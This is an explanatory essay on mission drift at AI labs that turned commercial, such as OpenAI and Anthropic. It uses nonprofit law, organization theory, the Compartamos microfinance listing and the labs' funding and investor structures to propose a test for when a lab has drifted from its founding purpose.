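# Mission drift at AI labs that turned commercial

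## Mission-driven organizations and the AI labs founded as such

Mission drift is a lasting gap between what an organization does and its founding purpose. Researchers have mostly studied it in charities, small-loan banks and other organizations that need income to pursue a social aim. The idea now applies to a handful of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Several of their founders said at the start that their main aim was to benefit humanity or make the technology safe, rather than to make money. These labs now sell products to millions of people and depend on outside investors, and one has listed its own shares on a stock exchange.

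A lab can sell products without drifting from its mission, just as a museum can run a shop to fund itself. Whether a lab has drifted depends on what its founders promised and on who has the power to change course. The lab's legal form partly determines who has that power.

### Control, surplus and duty

An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders, who elect the directors and receive whatever profit the directors decide to pay out. The directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Many give company money to good causes, but in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, they must be able to justify the gifts as eventually benefiting shareholders. Directors who neglect profit too much risk losing their seats or seeing the shareholders sell to a buyer who would tolerate less of this.

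A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its board controls it. In many charities the sitting directors choose their successors, while in membership bodies the members elect them. Directors owe their duties to the organization and its stated purpose, and in the United States the party who can sue them for neglecting that purpose is usually a state attorney general. Nonprofits vary widely. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, cites both AAA, a group of motor clubs with more than 59 million members, and the investigative newsroom ProPublica.

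A social enterprise is a business that its founders intend to serve a social purpose. The term describes an aim rather than a single legal form, so who controls the enterprise and who receives its surplus vary. Some social enterprises are nonprofits that charge fees, and some are ordinary companies with conscientious owners. Others are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. A PBC's shareholders normally still elect the board and may still collect the profits, but the directors' duty distinguishes it from an ordinary company. Ebrahim points out that this duty is loose, since the board itself decides how to weigh the competing interests (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*).

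### Why a nonprofit may not pay out its surplus

The nondistribution constraint is the rule that a nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to those who control it. Some nonprofit hospitals and universities make a great deal of money, and nonprofits can pay large salaries if the pay is reasonable for the work. They cannot issue dividends or let a founder keep the proceeds when the organization sells something valuable.

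The best-known argument for barring an organization from distributing its profits comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who set it out in 1980 in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* still treats his account, called contract failure, as the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist. A donor who pays for grain to relieve a famine abroad, for example, can't see whether it arrives. An owner of the relief organization could profit by not delivering it, and a contract would not help much because the donor couldn't detect a breach. If nobody can keep the unspent money as profit, most of that temptation disappears, so the donor has a reason to trust a nonprofit over a for-profit even without being able to check delivery. Hansmann applied the same reasoning to paying customers who can't judge the quality of what they buy, such as a family choosing a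 nursing home for a confused parent.

Scholars have criticized the contract-failure theory. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an early reply in the *Michigan Law Review*, keeps a refined version of it for organizations that live on donations but rejects it for those set up to serve their own customers, which solve a different problem. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further. It finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than companies, and it calls it a methodological error to compare what a nonprofit manager and a company manager would each gain by cheating. This criticism has some merit. A manager deciding whether to neglect the mission weighs personal gain against personal risk, and a high salary, a growing staff or fame can be enough gain even without a dividend. The constraint on distributing profits therefore removes only one of several motives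 for neglect.

Hansmann's argument seems to fit advanced AI well, at least for donors. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lab tested a system thoroughly before releasing it, and many of the people harmed by a serious failure would never have been customers. Someone who donated in 2015 to a lab that promised caution therefore had good reason to want that lab to have no owners.

The constraint also prevents a nonprofit from raising money by selling shares, because a share is a claim on future surplus. The nonprofit has to rely on gifts, loans and fees. These can support a research group of a few dozen people, but they are a poor way to pay for billions of dollars' worth of computing.

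### Hybrid organizations

Founders who want investors' money without giving up their social purpose usually end up with a hybrid organization, which pursues both that purpose and commercial income, with neither clearly subordinate. They can place a business under a nonprofit parent. The nondistribution constraint then binds the parent, while the business can take outside investors and pay them. Ebrahim notes that these investors typically get no seat on the nonprofit's board and no vote in choosing it, because either would create a conflict of interest. His example of a hybrid that works is *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, a newspaper organized as a public benefit corporation (PBC) and owned by a nonprofit, the Lenfest Institute. Founders can also write both aims into a single company, as a PBC does.

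Either way, the commercial aim has stronger backing than the social one. Investors and shareholding staff would be richer if the commercial aim always prevailed. The people the social purpose is meant to help, which for an AI lab may be everyone, mostly have no vote.

### What each lab said it was for

DeepMind is the oldest of the labs considered here. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, with the stated aim of solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. It was a venture-backed company from the start but had hardly anything to sell. Google bought it in 2014, and it has belonged to a listed company ever since.

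OpenAI began on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit, partly as a counterweight to Google. OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to earn money for investors. It also said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI said in its 2016 application for tax exemption that it had no intention of helping to develop commercial products, and that it planned no joint ventures with for-profit companies.

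In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control, to raise money. OpenAI (2019) said that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and people, and that no existing legal structure suited it. It called the new entity a "hybrid of a for-profit and nonprofit" and capped investors' returns. On paper this was not quite a hybrid in the strict sense given above, because investors signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their returns. OpenAI also said that it was still concentrating on new technologies, "not commercial products". It began selling access to its language models in 2020 and released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022.

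OpenAI next changed form on 28 October 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced the change in *Built to benefit everyone*. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26% of OpenAI Group's shares and kept the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

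OpenAI then filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reported the filing on 9 June 2026, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself* put the company's valuation at $852 billion. OpenAI has not yet listed. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December the target was the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. OpenAI was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in September, but cut both figures after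 investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

It is not obvious which statement of purpose should count as OpenAI's founding one. Taylor wrote that OpenAI was founded in 2015, that its mission is to ensure that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and that it remains dedicated to "that same mission". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The 2015 announcement contains no such sentence, but it does contain the two conditions about financial return and openness, which the present mission statement lacks.

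The copy of OpenAI's 2015 announcement now on its website omits a safety limit that was in the original. In the current copy, the founders hope that AI will be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In the press release, which Conn (2015) reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* on the day it came out, the phrase ends "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's site a day later.

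The word "safely" also disappeared from OpenAI's tax filings. Ebrahim found that the forms for 2022 described a mission of building AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by financial return, and that the form for 2024 replaced this with the sentence about AGI. He reads the change as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. The wording alone probably isn't enough to show that. OpenAI was already using the AGI sentence in 2019, though it then had a second half about "attempting to build safe AGI", and Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written to oppose the restructuring, quotes the AGI wording from OpenAI's articles of incorporation. The 2024 form may simply have adopted language OpenAI used elsewhere, but it left out the second half, which outsiders could have used to hold the company to account. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a report republished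 by ABC News, that the company's goals have stayed constant while its way of pursuing them has evolved.

Anthropic's seven founders, including siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI to build a company that "more clearly prioritized safety", in the words of ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). They founded it in 2021 as a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic never had a nonprofit parent and took investors' money from the beginning, so it did not go through a conversion like OpenAI's. It released its chatbot, Claude, to the public in 2023.

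On 18 November 2026 Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO), and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. The sale raised about $81 billion, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) ranks as the largest sum in any IPO. Anthropic leads on initial proceeds only. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, raised $75 billion in its June IPO, but its total reached $85.7 billion after the banks running the sale used their option to sell extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

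Reports of what Anthropic was worth that evening differ by more than $400 billion. The Straits Times gives about $1.75 trillion at the closing price of $97.17, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion at almost the same price. The most likely explanation is that they use different share counts. The higher figure implies about 18 billion shares, which matches the "fully diluted" valuation that Inquisitr reports, one that includes shares staff and others may yet receive. The lower figure implies about 13.4 billion, perhaps only those already issued. The shares sold in the offering are a little over 5% of the larger count.

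Musk, who had co-chaired OpenAI at its founding and left its board in 2018, started xAI in 2023. Its stated goal, to understand the true nature of the universe, was more a scientific ambition than a public-benefit one, and it gives outsiders little to measure the company's conduct against. By the end of that year, xAI was selling access to its chatbot, Grok. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so xAI too is now part of a listed company.

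Two more organizations serve as comparisons. Meta, the owner of Facebook, was an ordinary company long before it opened an AI laboratory in 2013, though it promised that the laboratory would work in the open. Paul Allen, the wealthy co-founder of Microsoft, started and funded the Allen Institute for AI as a nonprofit in 2014.

When OpenAI started, its backers pledged $1 billion and its founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that over the next few years, so it was easy to promise freedom from financial pressure. Four years later it was looking for billions. Anthropic has now made a promise in much harder conditions. At the Nasdaq opening bell, Dario Amodei said that the company would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. The investors who bought shares that morning may not want to wait that long. Founders of older hybrid organizations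 faced the same problem and tried to bind their successors with limits on payouts, assets that nobody could divert, and boards that shareholders could not remove. Some of those safeguards worked and others failed. The question is which ones hold when a mission becomes expensive, and whether any of the labs adopted them.

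## What counts as mission drift and what does not

To judge whether a safeguard against mission drift has worked, we need to define drift, which here means a lasting gap between an organization's conduct and its founding purpose. One hasty product launch does not count as a lasting gap, and new wording on a website does not count by itself because it does not change what the organization does. An organization also can't close the gap by lowering its aims later, because the standard is still its founding purpose.

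### Drift in the eyes of outsiders

An influential theory in *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) defines mission drift as a perceived discontinuity between an organization's actions and its image, meaning what outsiders take to be central and distinctive about it. Earlier writers had nearly always used the term as an accusation, but Grimes, Williams and Zhao wanted a theory that would fit any organization, including those that changed course and did well.

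On one account, drift comes from "values-based complexity", the many shifting and often incompatible values that society, an industry and an organization's own staff bring to bear on it. A university, for instance, has to satisfy regulators, accreditors, ranking agencies, journals and students. As these demands conflict, people lose their sense of which priorities come first, and the organization starts to act in ways that break with its past. The trigger can be mundane. Some American liberal arts colleges adopted new systems for managing enrollment and found that the systems brought in market values at odds with the colleges' commitment to teaching.

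The kind of break that follows depends partly on how attentive leaders are. Shell has used scenario planning for half a century to detect faint signs of change, and the theory predicts that such a company will change in a coordinated way. Where leaders are less attentive, staff improvise separately.

Whether a company changes its core business, such as its main customers or what it offers them, also depends on how freely its leaders can allocate money. Leaders with little freedom end up serving whoever supplies the funds, and may change the core. Leaders with far more money than they need may change it too, because they can afford undisciplined bets. America Online's chief executive, for example, used its soaring share price to buy Time Warner for $165 billion. Leaders who have about as much as they need tend to leave the core alone and change less central parts of the business. The largest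 AI labs arguably fit both extremes, since they spend enormous sums and depend on the people who provide them.

Outsiders then judge the new conduct on authenticity (whether it fits the organization's image) and responsiveness (whether it fits a changing world), which can vary independently. Coordination makes a change look more authentic. According to the paper, observers saw Google's moves into robotics and biotechnology as a deliberate extension of the company, whereas General Motors let its car brands overlap in price and seemed to have lost track of what each was for. Changes to an organization's core look more responsive. Netflix began making its own programs, while Liz Claiborne, which sold formal office clothes to women, made piecemeal adjustments as offices went casual, and declined.

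Acting out of character can therefore be a useful way to adapt. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, stayed close to its old business and did not rent DVDs online until 2004, seven years after Netflix was founded. Grimes has since told investors, in an article for Barron's, that there is "both good and bad mission drift". The 2019 article argues that drift can benefit the organization, but leaves open whether it benefits society. Survival is close to the whole purpose of a video chain, whereas founders who set up a lab to protect other people wanted it to survive only as a means to that end.

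Organizations accused of drift can respond with "mission work". They usually begin with public relations. They may play down the change, argue that it fits the old mission, or describe themselves more broadly, as Tesla Motors did when it became Tesla. If that fails, they change how they run themselves, either by tightening central control or by separating the activity that doesn't fit, as Disney did when it released its films for adults under another name, Touchstone.

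All of this is theory. The article offers propositions with illustrations chosen to suit them, and does not test any of them on data.

### Which mission?

A year later, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) replied in the same journal with *Anchors Aweigh?*. They mainly object that a theory of drift first needs a theory of the mission, and that the 2019 article treats a mission as a single purpose that everyone understands and accepts. They distinguish organizations that have one mission, those that assign several missions to separate units, and those that try to combine several into a coherent whole.

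Drift is fairly easy to recognize when an organization has only one mission. When separate units pursue different missions, the same decision can look faithful to one group and like a betrayal to another. Drift is even harder to judge when the missions are combined, because there is no clear point of reference. For example, a nanotechnology startup that does more basic science may be neglecting its products or investing in better ones. OpenAI after 2019, with a nonprofit above a business, roughly resembled an organization with separate units. Anthropic is closer to the combined kind because it wrote both aims into one company, so outsiders will probably have more trouble deciding whether a given product launch is drift.

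The reply also reverses some of the predictions. In an organization with several missions, conflicting values may protect the mission, because each aim needs people who care about it and will object if it is neglected. A lab whose staff argue about safety may be healthier than a harmonious one. Varendh-Mansson and her co-authors also doubt that outsiders forgive deliberate changes more readily, citing research in which people punished clear, intentional departures from expectations more harshly than accidental ones. This research supports their view somewhat better than the Google example supports the opposing one.

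Varendh-Mansson and colleagues use microfinance, the business of making small loans to poor people, as their example of a disputed mission. Nobel Peace Prize winner Muhammad Yunus attacked lenders that had become for-profit companies. They write that his criticism receded once defenders argued that the lenders needed outside capital to reach enough of the people in need. OpenAI gave much the same reason for creating its for-profit arm in 2019.

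Grimes, Williams and Zhao replied in the same issue, in *Beyond hybridity*, that their first article had already dealt with the main objection. They also traced the objection to the habit, among scholars of hybrids, of dividing organizations into those with one purpose and those with more than one. They think every organization has to cope with complex values. Shepherd, Williams and Zhao also question the research on hybrids in *A Framework for Exploring the Degree of Hybridity in Entrepreneurship*, and treat hybridity as a matter of degree.

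It is unfair to say that the 2019 article ignores complexity, because it describes organizations as full of conflicting values. But pressure from competing values is different from having two purposes in a founding document. A lab with two stated purposes needs a rule for when they conflict, because without one nobody can say which choices depart from the mission.

### Conduct or perception

The two sides disagree less about whether drift is a matter of conduct or perception, but the answer matters more. If drift is a perception, a lab can fix it by changing what people believe. One public-relations technique in the 2019 theory is to keep inconsistent actions out of public view. If that works, perceived drift falls while conduct stays the same. This is a problem for defining drift as perception, especially at AI labs, because outsiders can see so little of what they do.

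A purely perceptual definition is also hard to use consistently. Grimes and colleagues wonder what happens if employees "detect mission drift prior to external audiences", which makes sense only if drift can exist before outsiders perceive it. Their reply notes that earlier research treated drift as slow, unintended and often visible only in retrospect, and drift of that kind must exist for some time before anyone sees it.

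The perceptual view has some merit, though, because somebody has to interpret a mission before comparing anything with it. In *Mission in Motion*, Falk (2026) studied Sweden's largest nonprofit, a former state church that sometimes combines welfare services with religious activities. He ties drift to how the organization's representatives interpret its mission. An auditor could count all the meals and services without learning whether the meals are part of the church's mission or a distraction from it.

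Mission drift is best understood as a fact about what a lab does, measured against a purpose that people have to interpret. Public suspicion is evidence of drift, and sometimes good evidence, but it can do damage whether or not it is correct.

### Neighbors of drift

Several other things look like drift from a distance.

An organization may openly revise its mission. If it announces and explains the change before acting on it, people who relied on the old purpose can object, leave or go to court. A revision that comes after the organization has changed course only makes the change official. Google, for example, was already in several other businesses when its co-founder Larry Page said in 2014 that it had outgrown its mission statement. If the new purpose has little to do with the old one, even a timely revision publicly abandons the mission, and the dispute is then about whether the organization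 had the right to do so.

Goal displacement happens when a means becomes an end. The standard example is an official who follows a rule even where it defeats the rule's purpose. A lab might build powerful models to have a say in how the world handles them, then come to care about having the most powerful model for its own sake. This can lead to drift, but the lab's conduct may look the same under either motive for a long time. The difference appears when having the most powerful model no longer serves the original purpose and the lab has to choose between them.

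Failing at a mission while still pursuing it is not drift, as when a lab tests a model carefully but misses a dangerous flaw. *Mission drift or simply failure?* (Njiraini, Ndunge and Mathuva, 2024), a study of why social enterprises run by Catholic sisters tend to fail, makes this distinction in its title.

Hypocrisy from the start is harder to separate from drift, because it also produces a lasting gap between conduct and stated purpose. But a hypocritical organization never did what it promised. The only evidence of this is its early conduct, which is weak evidence when keeping the promise required no sacrifice.

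A mission can be at risk without having drifted. *Beyond mission drift* (2023) proposes the idea of "spaces of vulnerability" for social enterprises that never choose firmly between their social and financial goals. A lab that goes public may be in that position on its first day of trading, before it has done anything differently.

### Four constructed cases

Suppose a lab founded to make AI safe starts selling a chatbot and spends the profits on safety research. Its activities have changed a lot, but it has not drifted, because the sales fund its original purpose. Now suppose sales grow tenfold, the safety budget stays flat, and managers move researchers onto the product. It is still partly true that the lab sells chatbots to fund safety research, but that no longer explains most of what the lab does.

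Another lab might promise at its founding to publish its research, then stop because it believes publication has become dangerous. Whether this is mission drift depends on why its founders wanted openness. If they saw it as a way to spread the benefits of AI, keeping dangerous methods secret can serve the same end. If openness was itself the promise, the lab has broken it, however good the reason. The lab's motive is hard to judge from its secrecy alone, because it could be preventing harm or protecting a commercial advantage. It would help to know whether it still publishes harmless results that its rivals could use, and whether it sells the system whose methods it considers too dangerous to describe. Selling the system may be defensible, because customers of a controlled service learn less about the methods than readers of a paper describing them.

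The third lab rewrites its mission statement but has not yet changed its conduct. Outsiders may well perceive drift, much as Ebrahim did when OpenAI dropped the word "safely". The rewriting still matters because it removes a standard that critics could have used later, so anyone checking for drift should keep the old text and measure the lab's conduct against it.

The last case is the most difficult. A lab has always given outside experts three weeks to look for dangers in each new model, but its models are now so capable that three weeks is far too short. The lab's conduct has not changed, but it no longer does what its purpose requires. If nobody at the lab has noticed, calling this drift seems harsh, and failure is a better description. But if the experts report that they need three months and the lab refuses because a rival is about to launch, keeping to three weeks is now a decision.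 It is reasonable to count that as a change in conduct even though the schedule is the same.

### A working test

The cases suggest four conditions, all of which have to hold before an outsider concludes that a lab has drifted.

1. There is a baseline: a dated statement of purpose from the founding, together with evidence of how the lab behaved early on. The early behavior is needed to rule out hypocrisy.
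2. The lab's conduct has changed, and the change has outlasted whatever emergency prompted it. Knowingly keeping a practice that no longer serves the purpose counts as a change. New wording doesn't.
3. Pressure explains the change. It may come from outside, through investors, customers or rivals, or from inside, through staff who own shares or leaders who want to grow.
4. The founding mission supplies no justification for the change. The question is whether someone who cared only about the original purpose, and knew the present facts, would have made the same choice.

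Nothing here requires drift to be unintended. Ten deliberate steps, each defensible on its own, can add up to a departure that nobody planned.

The third condition has good support in earlier work. Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, attributes drift to heavy dependence on one provider of resources and to conflicting institutional demands. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term "amoral drift" to OpenAI, meaning the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure and lax legal constraints. The condition is worth keeping because the cause of a change affects which remedies work. A limit on investors' returns, for example, might relieve financial pressure but would not correct an honest mistake. A critic could still drop the condition, because people harmed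 by a careless lab have little reason to care whether it was under pressure or merely mistaken, and because proving the cause usually takes internal documents.

People can also disagree about the baseline. Almost any lab has drifted if the baseline is everything its founders wrote in their first year, but almost none has if it is "benefit humanity". Specific promises make a better baseline than general hopes, but many of them were about how to pursue the mission, and a lab may have good reason to change its methods. If the founders stated two purposes, a critic also has to say which took priority, or acknowledge that the founders never decided.

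Most arguments will probably be about the fourth condition. A lab can justify nearly anything by saying that it must stay at the frontier to make the technology safe. That claim could be true, but the lab's leaders are poor judges of it because they gain from accepting it. When microfinance lenders said they needed investors' money to reach more poor people, others could at least check by looking at who got the loans. A lab that says it must build the most powerful systems to make them safe should be able to name, in advance, a finding that would make it stop.

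## Dependence on funders and pressure from investors

A change in a lab's conduct counts as drift only if pressure explains it, and the obvious place to look for that pressure is among the lab's funders. Organization theory has a long-standing account of how funders gain influence, often without giving orders.

### How dependence becomes influence

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out the theory of resource dependence in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), arguing that whoever supplies what an organization cannot do without gains influence over its conduct. The amount of influence depends first on how vital the resource is, and its share of the budget is only part of that. An office, for example, spends little on electricity but stops working within minutes of losing it. For an AI lab, computing is both the largest expense and the resource whose loss would stop work soonest.

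A supplier also has more influence when few others could provide the same resource. A charity with a thousand small donors can risk displeasing any one of them, while a charity that depends on one ministry's grant can't. Finally, influence depends on who decides how the organization uses the resource. Cash leaves the organization fairly free, but a credit may be valid only on the supplier's own servers. The supplier has less influence in all these cases if it needs the organization just as badly.

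Managers who know that their organization depends on a funder will drop plans the funder would dislike without waiting for an objection. Outsiders may therefore find no evidence of threats or instructions, even where the dependence has changed what the organization does.

Cornforth applied this reasoning to social enterprises. Suppose a charity trains people who have been out of work for years, and it comes to get most of its income from a government contract that pays for each job found. The charity starts to favor applicants who are easy to place because the contract doesn't pay enough to help the others, even though nobody decided to abandon them. Cornforth adds that such an enterprise has to meet both business and charitable standards of good conduct, which conflict.

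Cornforth proposes remedies in governance and management. In governance, an enterprise can adopt a legal form that protects its purpose and recruit members and directors who will defend it. In management, it can either separate its trading from its social work or keep them together and choose staff who care about both. A weakness of separation is that the social side may still depend on the trading side's income. Cornforth drew these remedies from theory and earlier case studies and did not test them against each other. Resource dependence theory suggests a simpler remedy, which is to find more suppliers.

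### Compartamos, a lender that listed

Compartamos began in Mexico in 1990 as a nonprofit that made small loans to poor people. Its early money came from grants, some from CGAP, a donor group that promotes financial services for the poor. The founders moved the lending into a regulated company in 2000, and that company became a full bank in 2006. By the end of that year it had 616,000 borrowers, ten times as many as when its expansion began, according to Lewis (2008).

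In April 2007 the bank's owners, who had originally put in about $6 million, sold about 30% of it on the stock market for $450 million. Lewis reports CGAP's estimate that they earned roughly 100% a year, compounded over eight years. FutureLearn notes that none of the money went to the bank, which did not need new capital. Investors ordered 13 times as many shares as were on offer, and CGAP found that most of the buyers were mainstream fund managers and other commercial investors with no particular social aim.

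The profits came from borrowers who paid very high interest. Star Tribune (2008) gave the rate as at least 79% a year, while the Center for Global Development later calculated 119.3%, close to the 116.9% that Compartamos itself disclosed. Much of the difference from the Star Tribune figure probably comes from whether the calculation compounds the interest and includes tax. High rates don't necessarily mean high profits, because tiny loans cost a lot to administer. In the Center's example, a lender charging 70% with costs of 60% has only 10% left to reinvest. Compartamos kept much more than this example would suggest, with a return on equity of 53%, according to the CGAP figures quoted in *What Would Leland Stanford Do* (2007).

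Muhammad Yunus compared the microfinance bank Compartamos to a loan shark. Salmon (2007), in *Outsize Returns From Investing in Microfinance*, read CGAP's study as showing that the bank's profits had come at the expense of the poor people it was set up to serve. CGAP also asked whether aid money had ended up enriching private investors.

The founders, Carlos Danel and Carlos Labarthe, answered that profit let the bank reach more poor people. It kept most of its earnings and lent them out, and its number of clients grew 46% a year between 2001 and 2006, about twice as fast as in the late 1990s. They also argued that high profits would attract commercial money to a field that had relied on donors. CGAP thought the listing probably would have that effect. But the bank could have charged less and grown more slowly. Whether its loans made borrowers better off is a separate question for studies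 of microfinance's effects.

Compartamos was already charging about 86% interest before tax at the end of 2005, more than a year before the listing, so the timing doesn't fit the common account of investors corrupting a charity. Most of its shares then belonged to organizations with a public purpose. CGAP (2007) lists the original nonprofit with 39.2%, a fund run by the American nonprofit ACCION with 18.1%, and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private business, with 10.6%. Together they held more than two-thirds of the shares and accepted the high rates, perhaps because they believed the argument about growth. Directors and managers held another 23.7%, worth over $350 million at the listing price.

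The listing mainly made it harder for the bank to change course. The new shareholders paid about 12 times the book value of their shares (their portion of the bank's assets minus its debts), a price that made sense only if the high profits continued. Owners who had paid in $6 million could have cut interest rates and still done well, but those who bought in 2007 could not.

### The case against investors, premise by premise

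The argument that investors push AI labs away from their missions has four steps:

1. The mission needs more capital than donors will give.
2. The people who supply the capital can withhold it, or vote.
3. They prefer returns to the mission.
4. So the lab's conduct shifts toward returns.

Donors gave OpenAI far too little for what it wanted to do. Its backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, but OpenAI says the nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $10 billion in January 2023, and the second investment was more than 70 times what donors had given.

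Anthropic's needs are larger still. It raised $13 billion in one round in September 2025 and had raised $141 billion in total by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, total about $895.4 billion, according to the amended prospectus of 2 November, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Lower totals appeared in October because the first version of the prospectus left the figure blank and reporters calculated their own. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of sales, though sales are growing fast.

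AI labs' need for money comes mostly from the decision to build ever larger models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. A lab that has decided to compete at the frontier does need large sums, but not every organization that wants AI to go well does. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, has done useful research for years on gifts and grants.

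The second premise holds better for withholding than for voting. Several of Anthropic's computing suppliers also provide it with money. The table draws on Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. The later minimum for Google comes from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and the Broadcom terms come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

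| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Money the supplier has provided or offered | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | About $10 billion of shares bought under a 2026 agreement, and up to $20 billion more | Google can defer money if revenue misses set targets |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | About $5 billion of shares bought under a 2026 agreement, and up to $15 billion more | Money arrives in steps as computing capacity reaches agreed milestones |
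| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | Owns shares | Anthropic can cancel only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Broadcom | Rent on chips | Up to $42 billion in loans at 9% interest | The loans can cover only the rent |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | None listed | From early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice |

Google's condition is the clearest written link between a lab's funding and its commercial performance. Outsiders can't tell how demanding the targets are, because Anthropic blacked them out in the published contract. Anthropic says it has always exceeded them, and it had drawn none of the $20 billion by the end of June. The SpaceXAI contract carries a different risk, because SpaceX owns the rival lab xAI and its subsidiary could stop supplying Anthropic on three months' notice. The subsidiary will soon be providing about $3.1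 billion of computing a month.

OpenAI's dependence was once more concentrated. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze the company's work, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the *Harvard Law Review* chapter on the two labs. Much of Microsoft's investment was probably credits for its own cloud. If so, Microsoft met all three of Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions: it supplied the vital resource, had few substitutes, and limited how OpenAI could use the money.

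Anthropic's suppliers have much less power through shareholder votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary votes, held mainly by strategic business partners. A trust elects most of the board, and a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Amazon and Google have also agreed to limit their stakes to 12% and 14.99% respectively, although each can waive its own limit.

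Investors differ more than the third premise implies. GIC's *Anthropic raises 13B Series F at 183B post money valuation* (2025) lists a Canadian teachers' pension plan and the sovereign funds of Singapore and Qatar among the investors in the round. These funds invest on behalf of other people and can't easily give up returns for caution. Cloud companies that invest in a lab gain both when their shares rise and when the lab rents more servers. They can therefore want the lab to grow even while it loses money, which is a different pressure from wanting a dividend.

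Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation. The shares sold above the range Anthropic had proposed, so if any investors did hold back, others made up for it. Buyers may value the mission, or they may not expect it to cost them anything. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would encourage buyers to expect no cost.

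The evidence for the last step is the thinnest. OpenAI said in 2016 that it planned no commercial products, accepted Microsoft's investment in 2019 and was selling access to its models a year later. That sequence fits the argument, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the founders concluded they couldn't compete without far more capital and sought investors. In that case, their plans changed before any investor could pressure them. The crisis of November 2023 is better evidence of pressure, because staff and Microsoft helped bring Altman back after the nonprofit's board had fired him. For Anthropic, the evidence so far is mainly a statement of intent. The company writes in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," and explains that it needs the revenue to pay for the computing it has ordered.

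### Amoral drift in company law

Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift explains how a listed company can lose a purpose that most of its shareholders want it to keep. Suppose a bidder offers a good price for the company and plans to run it in a more profitable but harmful way. A shareholder might be willing to pay $1,000 to stop the takeover, but if she has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing is worth only about one cent to her. She therefore accepts an offer $50 above the market price. Other shareholders reason the same way, so the bid succeeds.

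Directors can anticipate a takeover bid, so they adopt the profitable policy themselves before a bidder appears. Many also believe that the law obliges them to maximize shareholders' returns, so the drift can happen even when no bid is expected. Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder protect the purpose in the company's charter, give some shares more votes than others, or install a board that shareholders can't remove, all of which take power away from ordinary shareholders.

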